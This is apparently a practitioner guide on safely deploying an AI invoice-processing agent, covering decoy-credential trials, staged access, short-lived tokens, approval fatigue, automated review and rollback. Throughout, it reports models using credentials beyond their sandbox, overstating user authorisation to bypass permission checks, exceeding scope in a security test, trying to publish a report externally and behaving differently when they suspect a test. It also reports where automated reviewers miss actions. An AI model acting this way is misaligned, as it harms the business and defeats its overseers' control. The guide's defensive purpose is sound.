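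The decoy still counts as a success, since the login failed only because the password was fake. The fix is to remove real passwords from the mailbox and ask the vendor which outside addresses the agent can reach.

Clearer instructions or a less sensitive filter can reduce needless refusals. More permissions wouldn't help, since the agent never tried to act. If one invoice in ten carries some kind of note, that makes 19 such invoices a day, and at six refusals in 20, the agent would return about six of them to the clerks.

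Reducing one kind of failure can increase another, so the wholesaler should rerun both halves of a test after every repair. One count isn't enough to judge a change in safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but the drop alone could mean fewer needless refusals or more harmful requests getting through.

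Pogorelec also reports that when Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A test with a planted password could conceivably trigger that block. The wholesaler should ask the vendor to show which model answered in each run, or it may judge the wrong one.

The zeros in the table are weak evidence on their own, because a count of zero in 20 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 14%. The two zeros for successful attempts are more convincing, because the accounting system refused every attempt and anyone can check the permission by hand.

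### What developers publish

Anthropic has measured something close to the decoy test. It put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec gives the November 2026 results as 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Both newer models are a large improvement on Mythos 5, but the gap between them is too small to guide a choice. Even if each model were tested in 1,000 scenarios, these rates would mean 31 violations against 33.

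Most customers would use Fable rather than Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The Mythos figure is therefore relevant to an agent built on Fable, though the vendor's harness could raise or lower the result.

The 3.1% is a rate for scenarios in which the sandbox was weak. It isn't a rate per invoice. To get from one to the other, the wholesaler needs to know how often its own agent would have both a reason and an opportunity:

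expected misuses = invoices × share where the agent meets an obstacle × share of those with a usable credential in reach × rate of use

Suppose 2% of the 4,000 monthly invoices, or 80, involve an obstacle. If a usable password is always within reach, a misuse rate of 39% gives about 31 misuses a month, and a rate of 3.1% gives about 2.5. If the wholesaler clears out its mailbox so that a password is within reach in only one in ten of those cases, the figures fall to about 3 and 0.25. With no usable credential within reach, both are zero. The calculation assumes that the agent would misuse passwords as often on blocked invoices as it did in Anthropic's scenarios, which is doubtful, but it shows why a customer with poor controls can have more trouble with the better model than a customer with good controls has with the worse one.

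Rates from everyday use are very different. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model), sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases. If the invoice agent needs ten completions per invoice, it produces 40,000 a month, and the same rate would mean fewer than four such cases a month, though monitoring can miss some.

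A security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is at the other extreme. The institute asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. An invoice agent should never work under such conditions, so this rate doesn't predict how often the wholesaler's agent would exceed its limits.

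Results on prompt injection have improved too. *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview, says the share of successful attacks fell from about 20% to almost none. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it included. The tests ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, so those products might do better.

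The wholesaler needs to test requests from clerks separately, because a model that resists instructions hidden in an invoice may still help a dishonest employee. The same system card reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its users at the lowest rate of the models compared.

An attack success rate near zero may still be too high for a mailbox that anyone can write to. If one attack in 1,000 works, and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

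### Whether the agent suspects a test

The main objection to all these tests is that models often suspect they are being tested, so good conduct in a trial may not carry over to live work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

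These figures don't measure how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction, and cheema criticises Anthropic for leaving this out. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it thinks the consequences aren't real. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation.

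The wholesaler can make the trial more realistic by using copies of real invoices, mixing the forbidden cases into a normal day's 190, and avoiding giveaways such as a "Test Supplier Ltd" or a mailbox with only three emails. It can also measure part of the effect of suspecting a test by running the same cases twice, once with a line telling the agent that this is a trial. If forbidden attempts become much rarer with that line, the agent's good conduct elsewhere in the trial deserves less trust. No change is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have suspected a test both times. Searching the vendor's logs for remarks about tests has a similar weakness, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

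Where enforced controls exist, they are a better answer, because they work whether or not the agent suspects a test. So the objection matters most for results that depend on how the agent chooses to act, such as the 19 cases in which it left the decoy login alone.

The wholesaler has to keep monitoring those limits after release. It can leave a decoy in the live mailbox and count the requests that the accounting system refuses. If the agent runs into its limits more often on live invoices than it did on similar ones in the trial, the trial probably overstated how well the agent stays within them.

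## Granting access in stages

A successful trial justifies trying the agent on live invoices, but not handing over the whole scope on the first day. Before the agent starts live work, the wholesaler has to turn the written scope into settings that its systems enforce. The first step is to have the agent log in under its own account, because a payment cap on that account has no effect while the agent logs in as a clerk.

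### Identity and credentials

The agent needs an account that nobody else uses. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, the US standards agency NIST says people have quickly got into the habit of sharing their own logins with agents. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

A separate account requires little more than a licence and some time from whoever looks after it. An easy mistake is to create it by copying a clerk's account. If the clerk covered for a purchasing colleague two years ago, she may still have the right to change orders, and the agent would then get that right too.

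The account then needs a credential. A permanent key is often the fastest way to connect an agent, but NIST points out that it usually gives too much access, works for anyone who finds it, and tends to be left unprotected in settings files and logs. OpenAI describes a safer method, in which the system issues a token when someone starts a task and ties it to that task, the running agent and the person who started it. The agent's software then exchanges this token for a narrower, short-lived one that covers one system and one kind of action.

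Suppose the wholesaler sets the narrow token to last 15 minutes. If an administrator stops issuing tokens at 4:00, the agent's last one expires by 4:15, even if nobody revokes it. A thief could still use a copy until then. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) deals with this by tying the token to a secret key that stays with the agent's software. The software signs each request with the key, and the accounting system rejects a token that arrives without a valid signature. DPoP would have made the stolen Drift tokens much harder to use.

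Short-lived tokens can make the agent less reliable, because a token may expire after the agent has entered an invoice but before it has prepared the payment. Some older accounting programs offer only permanent keys, so they can't use short-lived tokens at all. Short-lived tokens are also easy to set up badly. Many systems issue a refresh token that can obtain new short-lived tokens for months, so the 15-minute limit protects very little if the vendor stores the refresh token carelessly.

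### Limits in the accounting system

The accounting system should enforce as much of the scope as it can. Removing the invoice agent's right to delete suppliers doesn't affect its work, which includes no deletions. The common mistake is to leave general editing on. The agent's account should be able to edit only the address fields. If the software can't lock individual fields, the agent has to draft address changes for a clerk to enter.

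Caps on amounts stop legitimate work as well as mistakes. A legitimate invoice for $5,200 has to wait for a clerk. An agent trying to finish the job could also split the invoice into two entries of $2,600, so the system should add up all entries with the same invoice number before it applies the $5,000 limit. It should also track the daily total by account, because a total tracked by token would reset every 15 minutes.

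Row limits restrict how many records an account can read or change. A limit on bulk reading could have slowed the thieves in the Drift case. The wholesaler could let the agent open one supplier record per request and 300 a day. Copying all 400 suppliers would then take two days, giving someone a chance to notice. But after a long holiday, 350 invoices might be waiting, and the agent would have to leave some until the next day.

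### Separate systems, destinations and tools

The copy that the wholesaler built for the trial should stay separate from the live system, with its own credentials. Keeping it requires storage, perhaps a second software licence, and someone's time to refresh the data. Refreshing is risky because a full copy of the live system can include a live password saved in a configuration screen, or the live mail settings, which would cause a test agent to write to real suppliers. PocketOS's agent was also working in a test environment when it found its token.

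The agent's outgoing connections need a list of approved destinations, which the vendor has to apply because it runs the agent. When suppliers send a download link instead of an attachment, they will need a clerk's help. Approving a whole file-sharing site to avoid this would defeat the purpose, because anyone can open an account there. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it.

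OpenAI recommends a register of approved tools that records each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents allowed to use it, with a gateway that blocks everything else. The drawback is a delay before the agent can use a new feature. The usual failure is an approval so broad that it covers nearly everything. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% whose rules allowed nearly as much, for example by letting the agent run any program written in Python. The wholesaler would make the same mistake by approving "the accounting connector" instead of the five or six actions in it that the agent needs.

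These are the settings for the invoice agent once it has its full scope:

| Control | Setting | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One account for this agent, owned by the accounts manager, with no rights copied from staff | Wholesaler |
| Credential | Tokens that last 15 minutes, for the accounting system only, usable only from the vendor's addresses | Wholesaler and accounting provider |
| Supplier records | Edit addresses only, 10 a day; read one record per request, 300 a day; no deletion | Wholesaler |
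| Ledger | Entries up to $5,000, 250 a day, open months only; order number required | Wholesaler |
| Payments | Prepare only, up to $5,000 each and $300,000 a day; matched order required; account number filled in from the supplier's record | Wholesaler |
| Test system | Separate credentials, invented bank accounts, no outgoing mail | Wholesaler |
| Destinations | The accounting system, the invoice mailbox and the model provider | Vendor |
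| Tools | Read mail, draft a reply, read orders, enter an invoice, edit an address, prepare a payment | Vendor, from the wholesaler's list |

### Which actions need approval

Human approval suits actions where a mistake would do serious damage and be hard to undo, and which are rare enough for someone to review properly. Examples are sending money, making a change that later actions will rely on, such as adding a new bank account, and giving the agent more authority, such as a new tool. A ledger entry that a clerk can reverse doesn't need approval in advance. Checking a random sample of entries afterwards will probably catch more errors than asking a clerk to click "approve" 190 times a day.

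Before approving a payment, the finance manager should see the supplier's name, the amount, the order total, the last digits of the bank account and the date that account last changed. She should also see any other payments to the same supplier that week, so she can spot a duplicate. This information should come directly from the accounting system, because if the agent has misunderstood the invoice, a summary it writes will repeat the error and she'll approve the payment on that basis.

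Agents can also ask people for information in the middle of a task. NIST warns that an agent could ask for a person's password this way, which would let it act as that person. The Model Context Protocol advises against using its question feature for sensitive information. Clerks should follow a simpler rule and never give the agent a password, whatever reason it gives.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

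Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

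The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a finance manager guarding her firm's money should do better. Anthropic also sells the product that these results favour. Still, the decline within sessions is worrying for anyone who plans to approve 190 payments a day. If she caught wrong payments at the testers' overall rate, about six in seven of them would go through.

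NIST compares the problem to an attack in which thieves send someone login requests until the person taps "approve" to make the requests stop. An agent that asks for approval too often can teach people the same habit, even when no one is attacking them.

One remedy is to ask people to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Those rejections suggest that people read the plans, but not that they catch 39% of dangerous ones, since some rejections must have been about taste or quality. NIST mentions a similar idea, an approved "flight plan" that covers a series of steps.

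The finance manager could release routine payments as one batch after checking that its total matches the accounting system's. She would review a payment individually only if it met one of four fixed conditions: the bank account changed in the past 90 days, the supplier is new, the amount is above $3,000, or it is a second payment within a week. If 8% of payments meet at least one condition, she reviews about 15 a day. READY offers a way to test whether such a rule sends her enough of the bad payments.

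### Automated review

Another option is to let a second AI model approve the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode allows actions such as reading files without review, and a reviewing model checks the riskier ones before they run. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that tends to block when in doubt. If this filter blocks an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step. The reviewer sees what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to agree. It also removes the documents the agent has read, in case they contain hidden instructions. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

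Anthropic has published several error rates:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12% at first, 7% after improvements |

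The 17% rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded the user had agreed to it. At the wholesaler, a reviewer might treat a clerk's permission to change one supplier's address on Monday as permission to change another's on Tuesday.

If the invoice agent takes ten actions per invoice, or 40,000 a month, even a 0.4% rate of needless blocks would mean 160 blocked actions a month, about eight per working day. This is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to proceed.

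In the comparison with the testers, the automated reviewer stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only six that it had let through, so having both review every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The finance manager's time is better used on her 15 unusual payments than on repeating the automated reviewer's checks.

Anthropic also found less unintended harm in real sessions with automated review. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users choose the mode themselves and may do so according to the task, so the reviewer may not explain the whole difference.

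In another published test, an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is easy to overrate because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already only 0.09% without auto mode or any other added safeguard, which left the reviewer almost nothing to catch.

The worst figure comes from outside the company. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the risky changes never reached the reviewer because the agent made them by editing files inside its project, which auto mode allows without review. A test built from ambiguous cases should produce a high rate, so the 81% doesn't contradict the 11%. But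 the test shows that the wholesaler would need to ask which actions the reviewer never sees.

Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. At the wholesaler, automated review could replace most of the clerks' approvals of reversible entries, but it shouldn't replace the payment cap or the bank's requirement that the finance manager release the money.

### The release sequence

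The wholesaler can now widen the agent's access in four steps. A serious error here is a payment or ledger entry that has the wrong supplier or amount, or is made twice.

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving on | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Processes each day's real invoices in the copy, while clerks do the real work | 2,000 invoices with at most 2 serious errors | A third serious error: back to the trial |
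| Drafts only | Drafts entries and payments in the live system, and a clerk approves each one | 2,000 invoices with at most 2 serious errors; clerks catch at least 36 of 40 planted mistakes | A third serious error: back to shadow running |
| Capped live work | Enters invoices and prepares payments alone, for existing suppliers, up to $1,000 each, 50 a day and $30,000 a day | 1,200 randomly chosen invoices checked, with no serious error | Any serious error: back to drafts |
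| Wider work | Works within the full scope | None | Two serious errors in the last 1,000 invoices checked: back to capped work |

If the agent uses the decoy login or prepares a payment to a bank account that isn't in the supplier's record, someone should disable the agent's account before investigating, whatever stage it has reached.

Shadow running saves no labour, since the clerks still do all the work, but the agent's mistakes do no harm. As in the trial, the agent has to process each invoice before the clerk's entry reaches the copy. At 190 a day, 2,000 invoices take 11 working days, which should include the end of a month. Two serious errors in 2,000 give a 95% upper bound of 0.31% on the serious error rate, or about 13 invoices a month. That would be too many for an agent working alone, but in the next stage a clerk checks its work before it takes effect.

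The clerks are the weak point of the drafts stage. If they approve drafts without reading them, the agent will appear to make no errors. A supervisor therefore adds 40 false drafts, about four a day, which the system discards whatever the clerk decides. If clerks catch fewer than 36, the count of the agent's errors is unreliable, and the wholesaler should send clerks fewer drafts at a time before trusting it.

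During capped work, a clerk picks 20 of the day's 50 invoices at random and checks them properly, which takes about 100 minutes at five minutes each. If 1,200 checks over 60 working days find no serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 0.25%, or ten in every 4,000 invoices. The trial alone could only establish a bound of about 40 in 4,000.

This condition is strict, since an agent that makes one serious error in 1,000 invoices would pass only 30% of the time. If the wholesaler allowed one error in the 1,200 checks, the same agent would pass 66% of the time, but the bound would rise to 16 in 4,000. The choice depends on how much of a mistaken payment the wholesaler could expect to recover.

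Capped work also provides no direct evidence about how the agent handles invoices above $1,000 or from new suppliers. The agent can keep drafting those for clerks, and the wholesaler should review the results separately before it raises the cap.

Bad luck alone would rarely trigger the rule for stepping back from wider work. An agent that makes one serious error in 10,000 invoices would trigger it in about 0.5% of batches of 1,000, while one that makes a serious error in every 200 would trigger it in 96%. But at 20 checks a day, a batch takes 50 working days. A faster signal is the number of the agent's requests that the accounting system refuses. If that number doubles in a week with no change in the invoices, the wholesaler should return to capped work until it knows why.

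### Published checklists

OpenAI's guide ends with a checklist for security chiefs that covers many of the same points, including a list of all agents with their owners, narrow authority, realistic tests and a review after every significant change. It also recommends an "expansion gate", which means that before giving an agent more reach, the company writes down how it could fail or be misused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. The guide includes no numbers, which is understandable because it covers every kind of agent, but a company could follow it and still widen an agent's access after one good week. Each customer therefore has to set its own thresholds.

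OpenAI wants companies to rehearse their response to a compromised tool and to an attempted transfer of sensitive data before they give an agent broad autonomy. The wholesaler's table lacks this step, but the wholesaler could add it to the drafts stage and restore a backup at the same time.

Other checklists use different criteria for expanding access. The 90-day plan in *The Integrator Advantage* follows a fixed schedule, which is easier to budget for but gives little guidance on what to do with an agent that has made three serious errors by day 60. The wholesaler's sequence takes at least 82 working days, about four months, and longer if the agent has to repeat a stage.

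*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises checking and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. This is one of ten voluntary practices, written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. If a serious error sends the invoice agent back to drafts, the wholesaler should therefore fix the setting that let the error through as well as wait for a better record.

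### When the agent changes

A rented agent is likely to change over four months. The Trajectory Labs test used versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from 17 July. When Anthropic published the results three weeks later, it added that OpenAI had just released a new version of Codex's automated review, which could change the results.

A vendor can also replace a safeguard that the customer relies on. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on several plans would use auto mode by default from 14 August, so an automated reviewer would make decisions that people had been making. Customers who had set their own default kept it. A small firm on the Team plan had a week's notice, while large customers on the Enterprise plan got more time and a promise that Anthropic would notify their administrators before the change.

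So the wholesaler should ask the vendor for:

- version pinning, which keeps the wholesaler on a named version of the model, the harness and the vendor's standing instructions until an agreed date
- 30 days' notice of any change to these or to the tools, with a description of what will change
- access to the new version in the test copy during those 30 days
- a way back to the old version if the new one does worse

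If the vendor rents its model, pinning can't keep that model available after the provider retires it, and a pinned version may lack a security fix. The vendor will reasonably want to make urgent repairs without waiting, but it should tell the customer about them the same day.

How much to test again depends on the change:

| What changed | What to repeat | Where the agent works meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
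| The model | 300 new random invoices, the 40 awkward ones, every test of the limits | Drafts only |
| The harness or the vendor's instructions | The awkward invoices, every test of the limits, a full day without a reset | Drafts only |
| One tool | Attempts to misuse that tool, alone and together with the others | As before, with the tool switched off |
| The accounting system | Forbidden actions tried by hand, on the screen and through the API | Capped live work |
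| The wholesaler's own limits | Invoices just above and just below each limit | As before, under the old limits |

The vendor will have run tests, but they may not cover what worries the wholesaler. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered areas such as security, speed and recovery from faults. Most of those tests covered security, so few projects can have thoroughly checked what happens when another system times out.

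The wholesaler can check for unannounced changes by running the 40 awkward invoices in the copy every week, which costs about $40. If an update makes the agent fail 5% of cases that it used to pass every time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 will fail. A single failure may be random, so the clerk should run that invoice several more times before calling the vendor.

### NIST's work and the identity protocols

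As of early December 2026, NIST has no finished standard for the identity of AI agents. Its work on the subject has several strands:

- **Identity.** In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include and whether it should last for one task or permanently. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session in November, counts over 600 formal responses. NIST plans a project to demonstrate the answers in practice. Its August post drew on the comments, and a second post followed in October from Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.
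- **Tokens.** In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They aren't only about agents, but they cover the kind of credential that the wholesaler's vendor will hold.
- **Attacks.** On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them. Comments are open until 18 December.

All of this fits with NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which aims to produce voluntary guidelines and support industry-led standards. Companies that responded to a separate NIST request about agent security asked for much the same things the wholesaler needs. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists their most common requests, including narrow credentials, limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, monitoring with a way to reverse changes, and more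 human oversight where the risk is higher.

NIST's recent publications refer to AI systems as "super intelligence", so searching for that term as well as "AI" helps find the newer documents. In *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) trace the State Department's switch to a change of terminology by President Trump.

The protocols are further along than the guidance. NIST's August post describes several that a customer may meet in a vendor's documents:

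| Protocol | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives software limited access without a user's password | Established |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program an identity that other systems can verify | Established |
| DPoP | Makes a copied token useless without the matching key | Available |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Lets a token describe an exact action, such as entering one invoice of up to $5,000 | Available |
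| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets a company's own login service vouch for access from one application to another | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the task's origin and limits from one system to the next | Emerging |

Okta warns that software which connects directly to an application avoids the company's login rules. The Identity Assertion grant could help with this. If the invoice agent passes work to a second agent, the accounting system currently may not receive a record of which clerk started the task or what she allowed. Transaction Tokens address that weakness.

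The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* asks NIST to point companies towards emerging standards such as these instead of issuing detailed mandates, because teams cut corners when security is too burdensome. The foundation develops identity standards, so it would naturally prefer this. Meanwhile, the wholesaler can ask the vendor and the accounting provider whether both support OAuth 2.0 with narrow, short-lived tokens, and whether either supports DPoP. If the accounting provider offers only a permanent key with full access, the agent should stay in the copy.

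## Detecting and undoing damage

An agent that has passed every stage will still sometimes change something it shouldn't. Whether the wholesaler can repair the damage depends mostly on what it set up before the agent's first live action, because it can't back up records the agent has already overwritten.

### What to set up before the first live action

A backup is of little use if the agent can destroy it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, from September 2026, describes an agent that mistook links for ordinary folders while rebuilding a test environment. It followed the links to the live files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's Git repository and made its file history unrecoverable. Git keeps that history in an ordinary folder, as Zhong and colleagues point out, so an agent that can delete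 the files can usually delete their history too.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* to deal with criminals who destroy a company's data to extort money, but an agent with too much access can do similar damage by accident. The NCSC suggests that no customer account, human or machine, should be able to delete a backup. Anyone with a good reason to delete one would have to arrange it with the backup service through a separate channel.

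The NCSC also advises keeping backups for a fixed period, such as daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year, instead of keeping a fixed number. This matters for silent corruption because every backup made after a wrong change contains that change. If the wholesaler keeps only the last seven nightly backups and finds an error after ten days, all seven include it.

Delayed deletion, or soft delete, hides a record and erases it only after a waiting period. Someone has to notice the deletion before the period ends to restore the record. Railway introduced a 48-hour period for API deletions after PocketOS lost its database, but 48 hours could pass over a weekend.

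The invoice agent mostly overwrites records, and a delay on deletion doesn't protect against that. The accounting system therefore needs to keep every earlier version of a supplier record, with the time of each change and the account that made it.

The log should connect each change to a task and to the person who authorised it. OpenAI's minimum list also includes the agent's identity, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. To connect the vendor's log with the accounting system's, the vendor's software can write a task number into every entry, and the accounting system can reject entries without one. If an incoming email starts the task, the log should name the employee who set up that trigger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it.

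Finally, the wholesaler should practise restoring a backup. It can load last night's into the trial copy, compare the supplier balances with those in the live system, and time the exercise.

### Actions that can only be compensated for

An AI assistant in Australia, booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and had no way to put that customer back, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

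*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever will restore it already has the authority to do so, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Compensation leaves a difference that the company can accept, at a cost it can work out in advance.

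For the wholesaler, the classes might look like this:

| Action | Class | How to repair a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its order | No effect | Nothing to repair |
| Change a supplier's address | Restorable, until someone uses the new address | Write the old address back |
| Prepare a payment | Restorable, until the finance manager releases it | Delete the payment form |
| Enter an invoice | Compensable | Post a reversing entry; both entries stay in the ledger |
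| Release a payment | Hard to recover from a supplier, perhaps impossible from a thief | Ask for a refund or deduct the sum from the next bill |
| Send an email | Irreversible | Send a correction, though the recipient has still read the original |

The last two rows are why a person releases the payments and sends the emails.

These classes involve a lot of judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were rated harder to undo than in the draft. A vendor's statement that an action is "reversible" is therefore worth testing in the trial copy.

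### Finding silent corruption

One way to find silent corruption is to compare totals that should agree:

| Totals that should agree | What a difference may mean |
|---|---|
| Invoices in the mailbox, and ledger entries plus invoices passed to clerks | The agent missed an invoice or entered one twice |
| Each supplier's balance in the ledger, and the supplier's own monthly statement | Wrong supplier, wrong amount or a duplicate |
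| Payments prepared, and ledger entries due for payment | A payment without an invoice, or two payments for one |
| Address changes in the accounting log, and requests in the mailbox | A change that nobody asked for |

The figures should come from the mail server and the accounting system, not from the agent. Even then, errors can cancel out. If the agent misses one invoice and enters another twice, the invoice count still looks right, but two suppliers' balances will probably be wrong.

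Totals also can't reveal an overcharge that appears in both the ledger and the supplier's statement. To find one, the wholesaler has to compare each entry with the original invoice and the purchase order. A separate program can do this for all 4,000 invoices by reading the supplier, invoice number and amount from the original email. But if the program uses the same AI model as the agent, it may misread the same invoices.

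Random checks by a clerk can find errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. Suppose 20 of the month's 4,000 invoices are wrong. A random sample of 200 has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing all of them, so the clerk finds at least one about 64% of the time. A sample of 600 has about a 4% chance (0.85²⁰) of missing them all.

| Invoices checked in a month | Clerk's time, at five minutes each | Chance of finding at least one of 20 errors | Errors that could remain if the clerk finds none (95% bound) |
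|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 hours | 64% | 58 |
| 420 (20 per working day) | 35 hours | 89% | 27 |
| 600 | 50 hours | 96% | 18 |

These figures assume that the clerk recognises every error she sees. If she misses one in five, she has only about a 56% chance of finding an error in 200 checks. Even if she misses none, she will find on average only one of the 20 errors in 200 checks, and the other 19 will stay in the ledger.

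One error in 200 invoices suggests about 20 in the whole month, and there could be as many as about 93. So besides correcting the one invoice, the clerk should hold any unreleased payments that might have the same fault, find the cause, and search all the agent's work for the same pattern.

Suppose Thursday morning's check turns up an invoice that the agent entered twice. The supplier had sent a reminder with a new copy, and the agent read the delivery number on it as the invoice number. The accounting system accepted the second entry because it only looks for repeated invoice numbers. The vendor's log shows that the agent began doing this on Monday, after an unannounced change to the harness, and a search of the 570 invoices since then finds 14 such duplicates. The wholesaler should stop the agent, though it could have kept working under the usual rules for stepping back if the first duplicate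 had been the only one.

### A file system that can undo an agent's changes

The file system that Zhong and colleagues propose, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes provisional. It works as follows:

1. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its own version, as if the change were real.
2. A journal records every change, along with what was there before.
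3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS rebuilds that state from the journal and keeps the abandoned changes, in case going back was the mistake.
5. At the end, the user reviews what remains and either commits it to the real files or discards it. The agent can't do either.

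The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small programming projects in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a command that should only have checked the code for faults also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

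In the other three cases, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job. One setup script had overwritten two settings files, and the agent judged the new contents "safe and expected". The originals could still be restored because nobody had committed the changes, but the researchers didn't measure how often a user would catch such a mistake in the final review. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easier to spot than it would be in a project with thousands of lines.

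YoloFS caused little inconvenience in 112 routine tasks. Claude Code completed 99% of them with it and 98% without it, and users were interrupted an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9 without it.

YoloFS can't make an agent forget a password it has read, so it asks the user before the agent opens files outside the project, unless a rule already applies to them. It doesn't cover databases, web applications or cloud services. It could help if the wholesaler asked an agent on the wholesaler's computer to reorganise an exported supplier list, but it couldn't reverse a ledger entry.

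### Similar methods for databases

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to databases and other tools. Its software groups related actions. It lets the agent make reversible changes immediately, but holds emails and money transfers until the whole group is ready. If a step fails, the software undoes the completed changes, latest first, and discards the emails and transfers it was holding. For example, if the invoice agent enters an invoice but can't prepare the payment, the software would remove the entry and discard the email telling the supplier that payment is on its way.

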